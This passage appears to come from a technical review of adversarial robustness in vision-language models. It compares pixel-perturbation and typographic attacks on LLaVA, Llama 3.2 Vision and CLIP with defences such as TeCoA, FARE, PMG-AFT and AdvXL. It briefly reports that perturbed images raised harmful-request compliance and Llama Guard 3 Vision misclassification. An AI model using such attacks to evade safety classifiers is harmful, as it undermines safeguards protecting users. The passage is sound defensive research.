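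Text provides redundancy when it independently states what the image shows. Suppose a company report contains a chart of annual sales, with a caption saying that sales peaked in 2024. If the system extracts the caption as text, an attacker who alters only the chart leaves the correct year in the caption. If the system turns the whole page into one image, the caption is also made of pixels, and a single perturbation can affect how the model reads both. Even when the caption is extracted as text, the model has two conflicting sources and no third one to show which is correct.

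Attackers can also add text to an image. Zhang and colleagues wrote a wrong answer across each image as a banner. Among the models that combine images and text most deeply, the banner made 13.2% of the originally correct answers wrong, although these models could read it 81.0% of the time when asked to. When an image editor worked the wrong answer into the picture, for instance as a note on a chart, the figure rose to 28.2%. The models seem to give more weight to text that looks like part of the picture, and attackers can make their text look that way.

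### Accuracy and robustness in LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision

A more accurate model might also be harder to attack, because it starts with stronger evidence for the right answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions from VQAv2. Llama's language model consults image features through extra cross-attention layers, rather than through visual tokens placed in the text sequence. Meta trained it on about 6 billion image-text pairs, thousands of times as many as LLaVA used to learn to connect images with language.

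Fox and colleagues attacked the images with PGD, using 5 to 30 steps depending on the budget. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |
| 255/255 | 51.4 | 31.4 |

The paper describes Llama as the more robust model because it lost fewer percentage points, particularly at the largest budgets. But Llama also had lower clean accuracy, so it had fewer points to lose. As a share of clean accuracy, Llama lost about 23% at 8/255 and 15% at 16/255, while LLaVA lost 10% and 12%. By this measure, Llama was more robust only at 128/255 and above, where the perturbation can change a pixel by half the brightness range and is no longer subtle. At the smaller budgets, which matter more, LLaVA was both more accurate and more robust.

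Neither ranking is reliable. Llama's clean accuracy was far below the 75.2% that Meta reports for VQAv2, and Fox and colleagues think their prompts or image processing were probably at fault. The attack also looks weak. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the picture with any other picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly. Llama did better at 128/255 than at 8/255, but worst-case accuracy can't rise when the attacker is allowed larger changes.

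Two things may explain this. In the paper's formula, the loss depends on the image and the question but not on the right answer, so the attack may not have optimized directly against that answer. The scoring also accepted any response that contained one of the human answers as a string of letters, so "I don't know" would count as correct if a human answer was "no".

At 8/255 on VQAv2, LLaVA-1.5 scores 79.0% in this study, 67.4% under Cui and colleagues' attack on the encoder, 26.3% under Malik and colleagues' single APGD attack, and zero under their ensemble. The first two figures are for the 13-billion-parameter version and the others for the 7-billion-parameter version, but the difference in size probably doesn't explain the gap in scores. Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues found that a larger language model didn't improve robustness in their comparison of the four encoders described earlier.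 Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*, also saw no apparent link between size and robustness when they attacked images and text together.

FusionAudit gives a better answer on accuracy, because it applies the same attacks to 18 open models. Its strongest pixel attack, MANTIS, works on the first word $t^*$ at which the right answer $y^+$ and a chosen wrong answer $y^-$ differ. It maximises

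$$\log p\big(y^-_{t^*} \mid x+\delta\big) - \log p\big(y^+_{t^*} \mid x+\delta\big),$$

where both probabilities also depend on the question and the words before $t^*$. Ordinary PGD spreads its effort over every word of the answer, although the model may already be committed once it has chosen the first.

MANTIS turned between 39% and 70% of correct answers into wrong ones for the ten models with a clean accuracy above 70%, and more than 71% for seven of the other eight. The more accurate models were therefore usually harder to attack, though none was close to safe.

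### Assembled and jointly trained models

Zhang and colleagues grouped their 18 models in a way that is relevant to Anwar and colleagues' question about assembled and jointly trained models. The table's attack columns show the percentage of originally correct answers that each attack turned wrong at 8/255, so lower is better.

| Design | Models | Clean accuracy | PGD on the encoder | PGD on the whole model | MANTIS |
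|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts joined by a connector | 4 | 34.5 | 45.2 | 69.0 | 88.8 |
| Large-scale joint training, image enters once | 7 | 68.4 | 40.7 | 54.2 | 73.7 |
| Image features used throughout the language model | 7 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 39.8 | 56.8 |

The trend favours deeper integration, but the last row looks better than it should. PGD on the whole model made 39.8% of the correct answers in that row wrong, and another 24.6% survived both versions of PGD but failed under MANTIS. Together, the attacks therefore defeated at least 64% of the correct answers. This is a fairer figure than 56.8%, because an attacker needs only one of the attacks to work.

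Zhang and colleagues call the trend correlational, since the models also differ in size, training data and family. They give some weight to the Qwen results because those models belong to one family. As the Qwen designs integrated images and text more deeply, the share of correct answers that MANTIS spoiled fell from 59.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 56.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 39.2% for Qwen3.5-9B. The Gemma models don't show this pattern. MANTIS spoiled 71.5% of correct answers for Gemma3-4B, which takes in the image once, and 72.4% for Gemma4-E4B, which combines images and text from the first layer. Gemma4-E4B was also slightly less accurate than Gemma3-4B on clean images. Clean accuracy may therefore explain much of the trend, and it tends to rise with each generation of models whatever their design.

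The attacks may also have been weaker on some models. When a model ran out of memory at full image size, Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation on a smaller copy of the image, then enlarged the perturbation and added it to the original. Enlarging a perturbation makes it smoother and less precisely fitted to the model's input. If this happened mainly with newer models that accept large images, those models would look more robust than they are.

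Zhang and colleagues also investigated where in the language model an attack takes effect. They reran attacked images but replaced the activations, from the first layer up to a chosen depth, with those from the clean image. This restored the right answer at some depth in 92.2% of cases in the assembled models, compared with 25.6% in the most deeply integrated ones. They suggest that image features keep re-entering the computation at later layers. The 25.6% figure is puzzling, though, because replacing the activations at every layer should restore at least the first word of the clean answer in any design.

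None of the 18 models is the purest form of joint training, a single network that processes images and text in the same way with no separate visual component. Some newer models come closer by converting images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much like words. An encoder computes a vector $h_i$ for each position, and the model replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list, $e_1, \ldots, e_K$:

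$$q_i = \arg\min_k \|h_i - e_k\|_2.$$

The encoder amplifies small perturbations before this rounding, which could otherwise absorb them because every vector near the same entry gives the same token. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) tested FuseLIP, which uses such tokens and mixes them with text from the first layer onward. Its average accuracy on classification and retrieval fell from 77.3% on clean images to 4.0% with perturbations of 2/255 and 0.6% with perturbations of 4/255. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack ignored it when passing gradients back to the pixels.

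FuseLIP isn't a full test of joint training either, because its image tokenizer was trained separately and then frozen. An attacker can exploit this kind of component without access to the rest of the system. In the same study, perturbing an image so that its tokens resembled those of another image could make a language model write a caption that fit the other image.

Early mixing may even be a disadvantage when a model has several inputs that each carry their own evidence. In preliminary experiments, Yang and colleagues gave models between two and five frames of a video and attacked one of them. A network that joined the frames at the start was much less robust than one that processed them separately and averaged the results. They saw the same pattern in transformers that combined video, sound and text early. They attribute this to the attacked input interfering with how the network extracts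 features from the clean ones. Similarly, an altered chart in a document might distort how a model processes a separate caption.

A fair comparison would require training an assembled model and a joint model of the same size on the same data, then attacking both with the strongest methods available, which would be expensive. The largest model in FusionAudit has 12 billion parameters. For closed models, only the developers can run white-box tests. Developers have sometimes published such results. Fox and colleagues note that Meta did so for Llama Guard 3 Vision, a model that checks images and conversations for harmful content. PGD at 8/255 raised the share of harmful content that the model misclassified from 21% to 70%.

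## Adversarial training on images and text

Adversarial training adds the penalty that clean training lacks, for an encoder whose output jumps when someone alters the image slightly. At every step, it attacks the model in its current state and then trains it on the attacked inputs. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as one problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

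The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, as before. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the loss stays low under the worst perturbation within the budget. In practice, a few steps of PGD approximate the maximum, and with ten steps a training update takes about eleven times as much compute as an ordinary one.

CLIP took a lot of compute to train, so most researchers briefly fine-tune the finished encoder on attacked images. A few have trained new encoders on attacked images from the start, using more than a billion captioned pictures. The attacks in the results below change only the image; making text encoders robust is a separate task.

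### Fine-tuning with class names

Mao and colleagues introduced the first of these methods, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in the paper that also tested ordinary CLIP under attack. TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on labelled images and leaves the text encoder alone. If $s_k(x)$ is CLIP's usual score for class $k$, the cosine similarity between image and class name divided by the temperature, the loss for an image of class $y$ is

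$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[-\ln\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)}}\right].$$

Training with TeCoA moves the vector of an attacked dog picture towards the vector for the text "a photo of a dog" and away from those for the other class names. An ordinary robust classifier can recognise only the classes it was trained on. TeCoA keeps the link with the text encoder, so the fine-tuned model can still classify images by names that weren't in its training set. Mao and colleagues report an average gain in robustness of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

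They also tried a lighter method, visual prompt tuning, which keeps the encoder's weights fixed and learns a small addition to its input. This worked better than fine-tuning when the loss didn't use text, and worse when it did.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses in TeCoA's loss. It considers only the class names in the fine-tuning set, and the gradient shows why that matters. Let $h$ be the image vector, $t_k$ the text vector of class $k$ and $p_k$ the probability the model gives that class. Leaving aside the scaling of vectors to unit length,

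$$\nabla_h L = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_k p_k t_k - t_y\Big).$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image embedding $h$ is a combination of the class vectors. If a perturbation moves $h$ at right angles to all of them, the loss stays the same, so training doesn't teach the encoder to resist it. Yet the same movement may change how well the image matches a text that isn't one of the training classes, such as the name of a car model.

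The other weakness is that cosine similarity ignores vector length, so fine-tuning can stretch or shrink the image vectors without changing the loss. LLaVA uses the encoder's features without scaling them to unit length, so such changes could worsen the output of a language model trained on the original features.

### Fine-tuning without text

Schlarmann and colleagues propose a loss that uses neither labels nor text. Their method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), compares the attacked image's vector with the one that the original CLIP encoder $f_0$ produces for the clean image:

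$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2.$$

The permitted perturbations include $\delta = 0$, so a low loss also keeps the new encoder's clean features close to CLIP's. A language model trained on CLIP's features can then use the new encoder without retraining.

A small distance between vectors also protects classification. For any two image vectors $u$ and $v$ and any text vector $t$,

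$$|\cos(u,t)-\cos(v,t)| \le \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2}{\max(\|u\|_2,\|v\|_2)}.$$

Schlarmann and colleagues prove this for the original and fine-tuned vectors of one image, but the same argument works for a clean and an attacked image. If an image vector has length 10 and every perturbation moves it by less than 0.1, then every similarity changes by less than 0.02. In the earlier example, "dog" scored 0.27 and "cat" 0.23, so the answer would still be "dog". This doesn't certify the trained model, because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves the vector furthest.

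The fine-tuning makes two passes through ImageNet with ten PGD steps per update, which takes about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Two passes process about 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion processed in CLIP's training, and the attacks multiply the computation per image by about eleven.

Schlarmann and colleagues applied TeCoA and FARE to the same CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14), using the same images and attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the training budget after each method's name. The "others" are 13 datasets that the fine-tuning didn't use.

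| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does best on ImageNet, whose labels it learned from. On the other datasets, training at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 19 points for TeCoA and 12 for FARE. The losses vary by dataset. FARE's clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, but rose slightly on Caltech101, a set of everyday objects.

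FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 on the other datasets comes from PCAM, the two-class medical dataset. FARE scores 50.0% there on clean images and 50.2% under attack, so it probably gives nearly every image the same answer. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. The class names therefore made no difference to robustness on unfamiliar classes at this budget, and FARE's advantage is its clean accuracy.

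The same holds in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its captions for clean COCO photographs scored 115.5 on CIDEr with the CLIP encoder, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. Under an ensemble of attacks with a budget of 4/255, the scores fell to 3.1, 40.9 and 35.3. Targeted attacks at the same budget, with six target sentences and 25 images for each, succeeded every time against CLIP and never against FARE or TeCoA. Images that fooled LLaVA with CLIP had almost no effect on LLaVA with FARE.

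Robust encoders make LLaVA more likely to report objects that aren't in the picture. On POPE, a test of such errors, its score fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. FARE also helped in a test it wasn't designed for. With CLIP, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 harmful requests when the image was unperturbed and 24 when it was perturbed at 16/255. With FARE, the number rose only from 13 to 15. Schlarmann and colleagues call this result preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, since attacks of this kind keep improving.

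### Keeping the original model's knowledge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, keep TeCoA's class names but add two terms to the loss. Their method is PMG-AFT. If $P$ gives the class probabilities from the encoder in training and $P_0$ those from the original CLIP, the loss for an attacked image is

$$L = L_{\text{TeCoA}} + \alpha\, D\big(P(x+\delta)\,\|\,P_0(x+\delta)\big) + \beta\, D\big(P(x+\delta)\,\|\,P(x)\big).$$

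$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. The $\alpha$ term keeps the new encoder's outputs close to those of the original CLIP, and the $\beta$ term keeps its outputs for attacked images close to those for clean images.

CLIP is the teacher here and has to judge the attacked image. Its answers may often stay the same under the training attacks, because those attacks target the new encoder. Otherwise CLIP would seem a strange choice, since attacks fool it easily. In one variant, the first term matched the two encoders' features by ordinary distance instead of matching their answers, and robust accuracy fell from 32.0% to 22.9%. FARE also matches features, but it takes its target from the clean image.

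The main experiment fine-tuned a small CLIP encoder, ViT-B/32, on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table gives average percentage accuracy on 16 datasets, with attacks at 1/255.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0 | 17.4 | 1.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 54.8 | 13.8 | – | 234 |
| TeCoA | 47.0 | 27.0 | 10.3 | 551 |
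| PMG-AFT | 55.7 | 32.0 | 17.9 | 849 |

Fine-tuning on clean images alone lowers accuracy by about five points, so PMG-AFT's drop of about four may come more from the small dataset than from the attacks. Adding the $\alpha$ term raised clean accuracy by 11.3 points and robust accuracy by 1.5. Adding the $\beta$ term next raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6.

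Replacing the ten-step attack with AutoAttack nearly halves PMG-AFT's robust accuracy and, on CIFAR-10, reduces TeCoA's from 40.8% to 10.0%, so the ten-step results overstate the robustness of all of these models. The perturbation budget is also only a quarter of the larger one in FARE's classification tests, so even the AutoAttack figures reflect fairly weak protection.

Two methods from 2026 change other parts of the recipe. R-Adapt changes only the early layers of CLIP's encoder. AdvFLYP fine-tunes on image-text pairs, so its loss covers a much wider range of text than a list of class names. Both are reasonable ways to limit overfitting. But a brief fine-tuning run still trains the encoder on only a small sample of attacked images, and a larger sample might help more than a better loss.

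### Training on attacked images from the start

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained image encoders with AdvXL, a method that applies CLIP's contrastive loss to attacked web images. Every image is altered to make the encoder match it with the wrong caption. The text encoder was trained earlier on clean data and stays frozen.

To keep the computation manageable, AdvXL does most of its training with small images and weak attacks. In tests with a small encoder, reducing the images from 224 to 112 pixels a side cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by two points. One attack step worked as well as three during this initial phase. A much shorter final phase then uses full-size images and three attack steps.

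The largest AdvXL model, with a billion parameters, trained on 5.12 billion samples from DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned web images, and then briefly on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy is 83.9% on clean images and 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255. The previous record under this attack was 59.6%, from a model trained on ImageNet's labels alone. Training the AdvXL model took about 12 times as much computation, roughly $6\times10^{20}$ operations, and would have needed about 20 times more without the savings.

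*Double Visual Defense* extends this approach to the whole of LLaVA. Its encoder, ΔCLIP, also learns from DataComp-1B, with equal numbers of original captions and machine-written ones. The loss has an extra term for writing captions. Training has three phases:

| Image size | Samples | PGD steps | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
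| 336 × 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

This took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. The next table compares ΔCLIP with the fine-tuned encoders, all under two 100-step versions of APGD. The last two columns give average percentages over nine datasets other than ImageNet and its variants.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Nine others, clean | Nine others, 4/255 |
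|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 0 | 72.7 | 0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 23.3 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 56.3 |

ΔCLIP keeps about three quarters of its clean accuracy on the nine datasets, while FARE keeps less than half. On Stanford Cars, which has many similar car models, ΔCLIP scores 88.0% under attack and FARE 12.7%. But on EuroSAT, ΔCLIP scores only 5.0% under attack, compared with FARE's 11.1%.

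ΔCLIP's robustness probably lowers its clean accuracy, although the table suggests otherwise. Its encoder is larger than the others, takes larger images than the two fine-tuned ones, and was trained on newer data. A cleanly trained encoder with the same advantages would probably score higher than OpenAI's CLIP. Training data makes a large difference on Stanford Cars, where a clean CLIP of the usual size scores 77.9% with OpenAI's data and 89.6% with another web dataset, LAION-400M.

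*Double Visual Defense* then builds ΔLLaVA by putting ΔCLIP into LLaVA. A second version, Δ²LLaVA, is also trained on attacked images during instruction tuning. These images are altered to make the language model predict the wrong next word. The table shows the results for captions (COCO, CIDEr) and questions (VQAv2, accuracy in per cent), with Δ²LLaVA trained at 8/255.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
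|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

Most of the improvement over FARE comes from the encoder. The second round of adversarial training adds 11 points on questions at 8/255 but loses five points on clean questions and 11 on clean captions. That may be worthwhile for a system expected to face strong attacks. For other uses, ΔLLaVA looks like the better choice.

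Targeted attacks at 16/255 still produced the attacker's sentence 65.0% of the time with FARE and 26.7% with TeCoA, but only 3.3% with Δ²LLaVA. These rates can understate the damage, because any output other than the target counts as a failed attack, however wrong it is. At 4/255, the targeted attacks never succeeded against TeCoA, but its captions for the attacked images scored only 65.2 on CIDEr, compared with 107.8 for Δ²LLaVA.

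At the largest budget, some images optimised against Δ²LLaVA began to show parts of the target sentence as visible writing, although the attack was not designed to produce words. Apparently, faint patterns no longer work against this model, so the attack has to put the message into the picture where a person might notice it.

### Robust encoders in the same language model

Malik and colleagues built versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B with different robust encoders and attacked them all with the ensemble at 8/255. In the table, the caption score is the average CIDEr on COCO and Flickr30k, and the question score is the average accuracy on four datasets. With ordinary CLIP, the caption score under attack was about 1 and the question score was about 0.

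| Encoder | What it learned from under attack | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARE | ImageNet images, after clean CLIP training | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | Web captions, then ImageNet labels | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |

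FARE did much better in its own paper, against smaller perturbations. Scores also depend on the details of the test. At 8/255 on COCO, FARE scores 30.4 in *Double Visual Defense* and 17.9 here, although both studies use an attack that retries the images it fails on at first. The two studies used different samples and image sizes, so ΔLLaVA's scores aren't directly comparable with the scores here.

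Malik and colleagues then used adversarial training during instruction tuning with AdvXLCLIP-L, taking three PGD steps at 4/255. They updated the connecting layer and the language model but kept the encoder fixed. This raised the scores under attack to 43.5 for captions and 30.2% for questions, and lowered the clean scores to 92.1 and 49.4%. When they updated the encoder as well, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1. Δ²LLaVA also updated its encoder, but at one twentieth of the usual learning rate, which may be slow enough to preserve what the encoder had learned.

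The same training failed on a model with ordinary CLIP. The clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 and question accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%, and both were zero under attack. *Double Visual Defense* also reports that its own attempt with ordinary CLIP crashed completely. This is probably because an attack can move an ordinary encoder's features almost anywhere, so the visual tokens contain little reliable evidence of the right answer. The language model can then lower its loss only by relying less on the image, which also hurts its performance on clean images.

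### Was it the text?

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale multimodal adversarial pretraining is the critical factor, and that scale on images alone is not enough. Their main evidence is the gap between ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet, and the AdvXL encoders, trained on web captions. But ViT-B/16 has about 87 million parameters, compared with about 300 million for AdvXLCLIP-L, and it was trained on 1.3 million images instead of over a billion. Because ViT-B/16 lacks both scale and text, the comparison can't show whether scale on images alone would be enough.

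The clean scores also suggest a different reading, in which the number of attacked images used in training largely determines how much performance survives an attack, while captions mostly determine how good the clean performance is. Under attack, ViT-B/16 keeps 13% of its clean caption score and FARE keeps 15%, while AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L keep 40% and 43%. On questions, the first two keep 28% and 29%, and the other two 49% and 50%. FARE's encoder began as CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captions, yet it keeps hardly more than ViT-B/16, which was trained without captions. Both were trained on few attacked images. Four encoders aren't enough to establish this reading, and in this table the encoders trained on the most attacked images are also the ones that learned from attacked images with captions.

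As further evidence, Malik and colleagues learned a linear map $W$ from the features of each of several robust encoders to CLIP's image vectors, by maximising the cosine similarity between $W f_{\text{robust}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{CLIP}}(x)$. They then used CLIP's text encoder to classify attacked images. The AdvXL encoders did well, and all the encoders trained only on ImageNet did worse, including ConvNeXt-L, a fairly large network. This makes size a less likely explanation for the gap, but the difference in training data could still explain it.

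More data improves robustness even without captions. In Wang, Li and colleagues' experiments, a ViT-L encoder trained on ImageNet reached 54.7% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. Replacing most of ImageNet with a labelled set of 13 million images, while keeping the number of training samples the same, raised this to 56.1%, and tripling the pretraining samples raised it to 58.3%. Moving to 400 million captioned images and tripling the samples again gave 62.2%. This last gain was the largest, but the step added both captions and about 30 times as many different images.

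*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found the same benefit on CIFAR-10. Its best classifier trained on 500 million samples, seven eighths of them synthetic, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. A model trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7%. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so these results don't show how well training with labels alone would work for a general-purpose encoder.

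The comparison of TeCoA and FARE is the best-controlled evidence so far, because both started from the same encoder and used the same images. Class names added nothing to robustness on unfamiliar classes in that comparison. But both methods inherited features that CLIP had learned from captions, and a short list of class names is a much poorer source of text than a billion captions.

### What text could add

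When adversarial training uses class names, the encoder can learn which changes in an image vector would alter the answer, and the finished model can recognise new classes from their names. *Language-Driven Anchors for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* trains image models to match fixed text vectors, but reports that this works poorly at first because the text vectors are too similar. Suppose an encoder puts a dog image exactly on the vector for "dog". If the vectors for "dog" and "cat" have a cosine of 0.9, an attacker needs to turn the image vector by only 13 degrees to reach the halfway point, compared with 30 degrees if the cosine is 0.5. The method therefore spreads the text vectors apart before training the image model.

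*Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses text to guide the model's attention over the image during fine-tuning. Like FARE and PMG-AFT, the method is designed to preserve clean accuracy.

Adversarial training with full captions could protect more of the image than training with class names. If the training text is just "dog", the attack only needs to disrupt the features that identify the dog, so the encoder learns to keep only those stable. With a caption like "a brown dog asleep on a red sofa", the attack can also target the colour, the pose or the sofa, so the encoder learns to keep those stable too. QT-AFT (2025) applies this idea to fine-tuning by replacing class names with richer captions. This should matter most for models like LLaVA, whose users may ask about anything in the image.

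The third possible contribution is to make the encoder's features easier for a language model to use. AdvXL-G is larger than AdvXLCLIP-L and had extra adversarial training on ImageNet's labels, yet it does worse in LLaVA. On clean images from TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, it scores 22.6%, compared with 39.0% for AdvXLCLIP-L and 9.8% for the encoder trained only on ImageNet. A model can tell dog breeds apart without reading, so the label training probably weakened features that the captions had taught. More usable features raise the caption-trained encoder's score under attack mainly by raising its clean score, which is little evidence about whether captions make features harder to attack.

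### An experiment that would settle it

To isolate the effect of text, one would keep the images, network, attack and number of samples the same, and change only what the encoder learns to match. Three encoders would be enough for a first test:

1. One matches attacked images to their captions, as AdvXL does.
2. One matches them to class labels. Searching the captions for class names would label only a small share of the images, as Fang and colleagues found, so another classifier might have to supply the rest.
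3. One matches them to the clean features of an encoder that learned from images alone, such as DINOv2. This is FARE's loss with a teacher that never saw text.

Each encoder would also need a counterpart trained the same way on clean images, to separate poor robustness from poor features. The researchers would then measure robustness with a simple classifier on top of each encoder and again inside LLaVA, with the same training and the same ensemble of attacks. If the caption-trained encoder kept a larger share of its counterpart's accuracy in both tests, training on captions would be making the features more robust. If it led only in LLaVA, and its clean counterpart led there by a similar factor, training on captions would be making the features easier for the language model to use.

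AdvXL's ViT-L run on 400 million captioned images took about $9\times10^{19}$ operations, a seventh of what its largest model needed. A well-funded laboratory could therefore afford three such runs and the matching runs on clean data, which need less compute. A pilot with a smaller encoder on Fang and colleagues' 15 million Flickr images would take far less compute, but it might miss an effect that appears only at scale. In AdvXL, enlarging the encoder from ViT-L to ViT-H added only 0.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet, but 2.2 points on the larger labelled set.

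## Protecting several inputs at once

Making an image encoder robust doesn't protect against an attacker who edits the text. Yang and colleagues' cross-checking model has a similar gap, because it assumes that at most one input is corrupt. Anwar and colleagues asked whether a multimodal model can be robust if its separate modalities aren't. Tests so far suggest that it can't, and that protecting each modality separately may not be enough.

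### Protecting one input can weaken another

*Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2022 study by Wang and colleagues, who worked with fusion detectors on the KITTI driving data. They found that adversarial training against attacks on one channel can make a detector less robust to attacks on another. Their remedy was to train against attacks on several channels. The survey doesn't give the size of the effect, but a linear model shows how it can arise.

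In Kim and Ghosh's example, a camera and a laser both measure a shared quantity, and each also measures one of its own, with a weight of 1 for the camera's and 5 for the laser's. The model splits a weight of 10 between the camera's measurement of the shared quantity ($g_1$) and the laser's ($g_2$). If we replace the example's random noise with an attacker who can change each value from a sensor by up to $\varepsilon$, the largest error with nonnegative weights is $\varepsilon(1+g_1)$ through the camera and $\varepsilon(5+g_2)$ through the laser.

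| $g_1$ (camera) | $g_2$ (laser) | Camera attacked | Laser attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $\varepsilon$ | $15\varepsilon$ | $16\varepsilon$ |
| 5 | 5 | $6\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon$ | $16\varepsilon$ |
| 7 | 3 | $8\varepsilon$ | $8\varepsilon$ | $16\varepsilon$ |

Training only against camera attacks favours the weights in the top row. Attacks on the camera then do almost no damage, but an attack on the laser does 50% more damage than with an even split. The bottom row is best against an attacker who can attack one sensor of their choice. If the attacker can reach both sensors, every row is equally bad.

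A deep network can also learn features that respond less to small changes in either sensor, which would lower the total. So the trade-off isn't inevitable, but training against attacks on one channel does nothing to prevent it.

### Measuring which modality is weakest

VARMAT (vulnerability-aware robust multimodal adversarial training) is designed to reduce and balance the weaknesses of all the modalities. It comes from the 2025 paper in which Zhang and colleagues argue that dependencies between modalities make models easier to attack. Its attacks change the features that the model computes from each modality instead of the raw pixels or sound, so the researchers can set every modality's attack budget in the same way, as a fraction of the length of its feature vector.

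Let $x_m$ be the features of modality $m$, $\lambda$ the total strength of the attack and $w_m$ the share of it that the attacker spends on modality $m$. For a small perturbation, the loss can rise by about

$$\Delta L \approx \lambda \sum_m w_m\, \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|\,\|x_m\|.$$

A modality's vulnerability is the length of its features times the length of its gradient. Suppose the video features have length 10 and a gradient of length 0.2, and the sound features have length 5 and a gradient of length 0.1. The vulnerability is then 2 for video and 0.5 for sound. With a budget of $\lambda = 0.2$, an attacker who splits it equally between the two raises the loss by 0.25, and one who uses it all on the video raises the loss by 0.4.

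Zhang and colleagues built an attack that shifts more of the perturbation budget to the more vulnerable modalities. On CMU-MOSEI, a dataset of opinion videos with sound and text, it lowered the scores of adversarially trained models by 0.6 to 8.1 points more than PGD with the budget split equally across modalities.

Training directly on this attack worked badly, so VARMAT uses a penalty instead. At each step it perturbs all the modalities with a fast one-step attack, trains the model on the result, and adds

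$$\beta \sum_m \|\nabla_{x_m} L\|$$

to the loss, with the gradients taken on clean features. The penalty leaves out the feature length because a model could otherwise lower it by shrinking its features. That would also shrink the attack, whose budget is a fraction of the feature length. When the researchers tried penalising the whole product, one model scored 75.8% under the feature attack but only 7.2% under an attack on its raw inputs.

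The table shows the effect of adding the penalty to four existing methods of fast adversarial training. Each score is the percentage of examples that the model classifies correctly both before and after a ten-step PGD attack with $\lambda = 0.5$. The task in UR-FUNNY is to predict whether a speaker is being funny, and AVMNIST combines images of digits with sound.

| Training method | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
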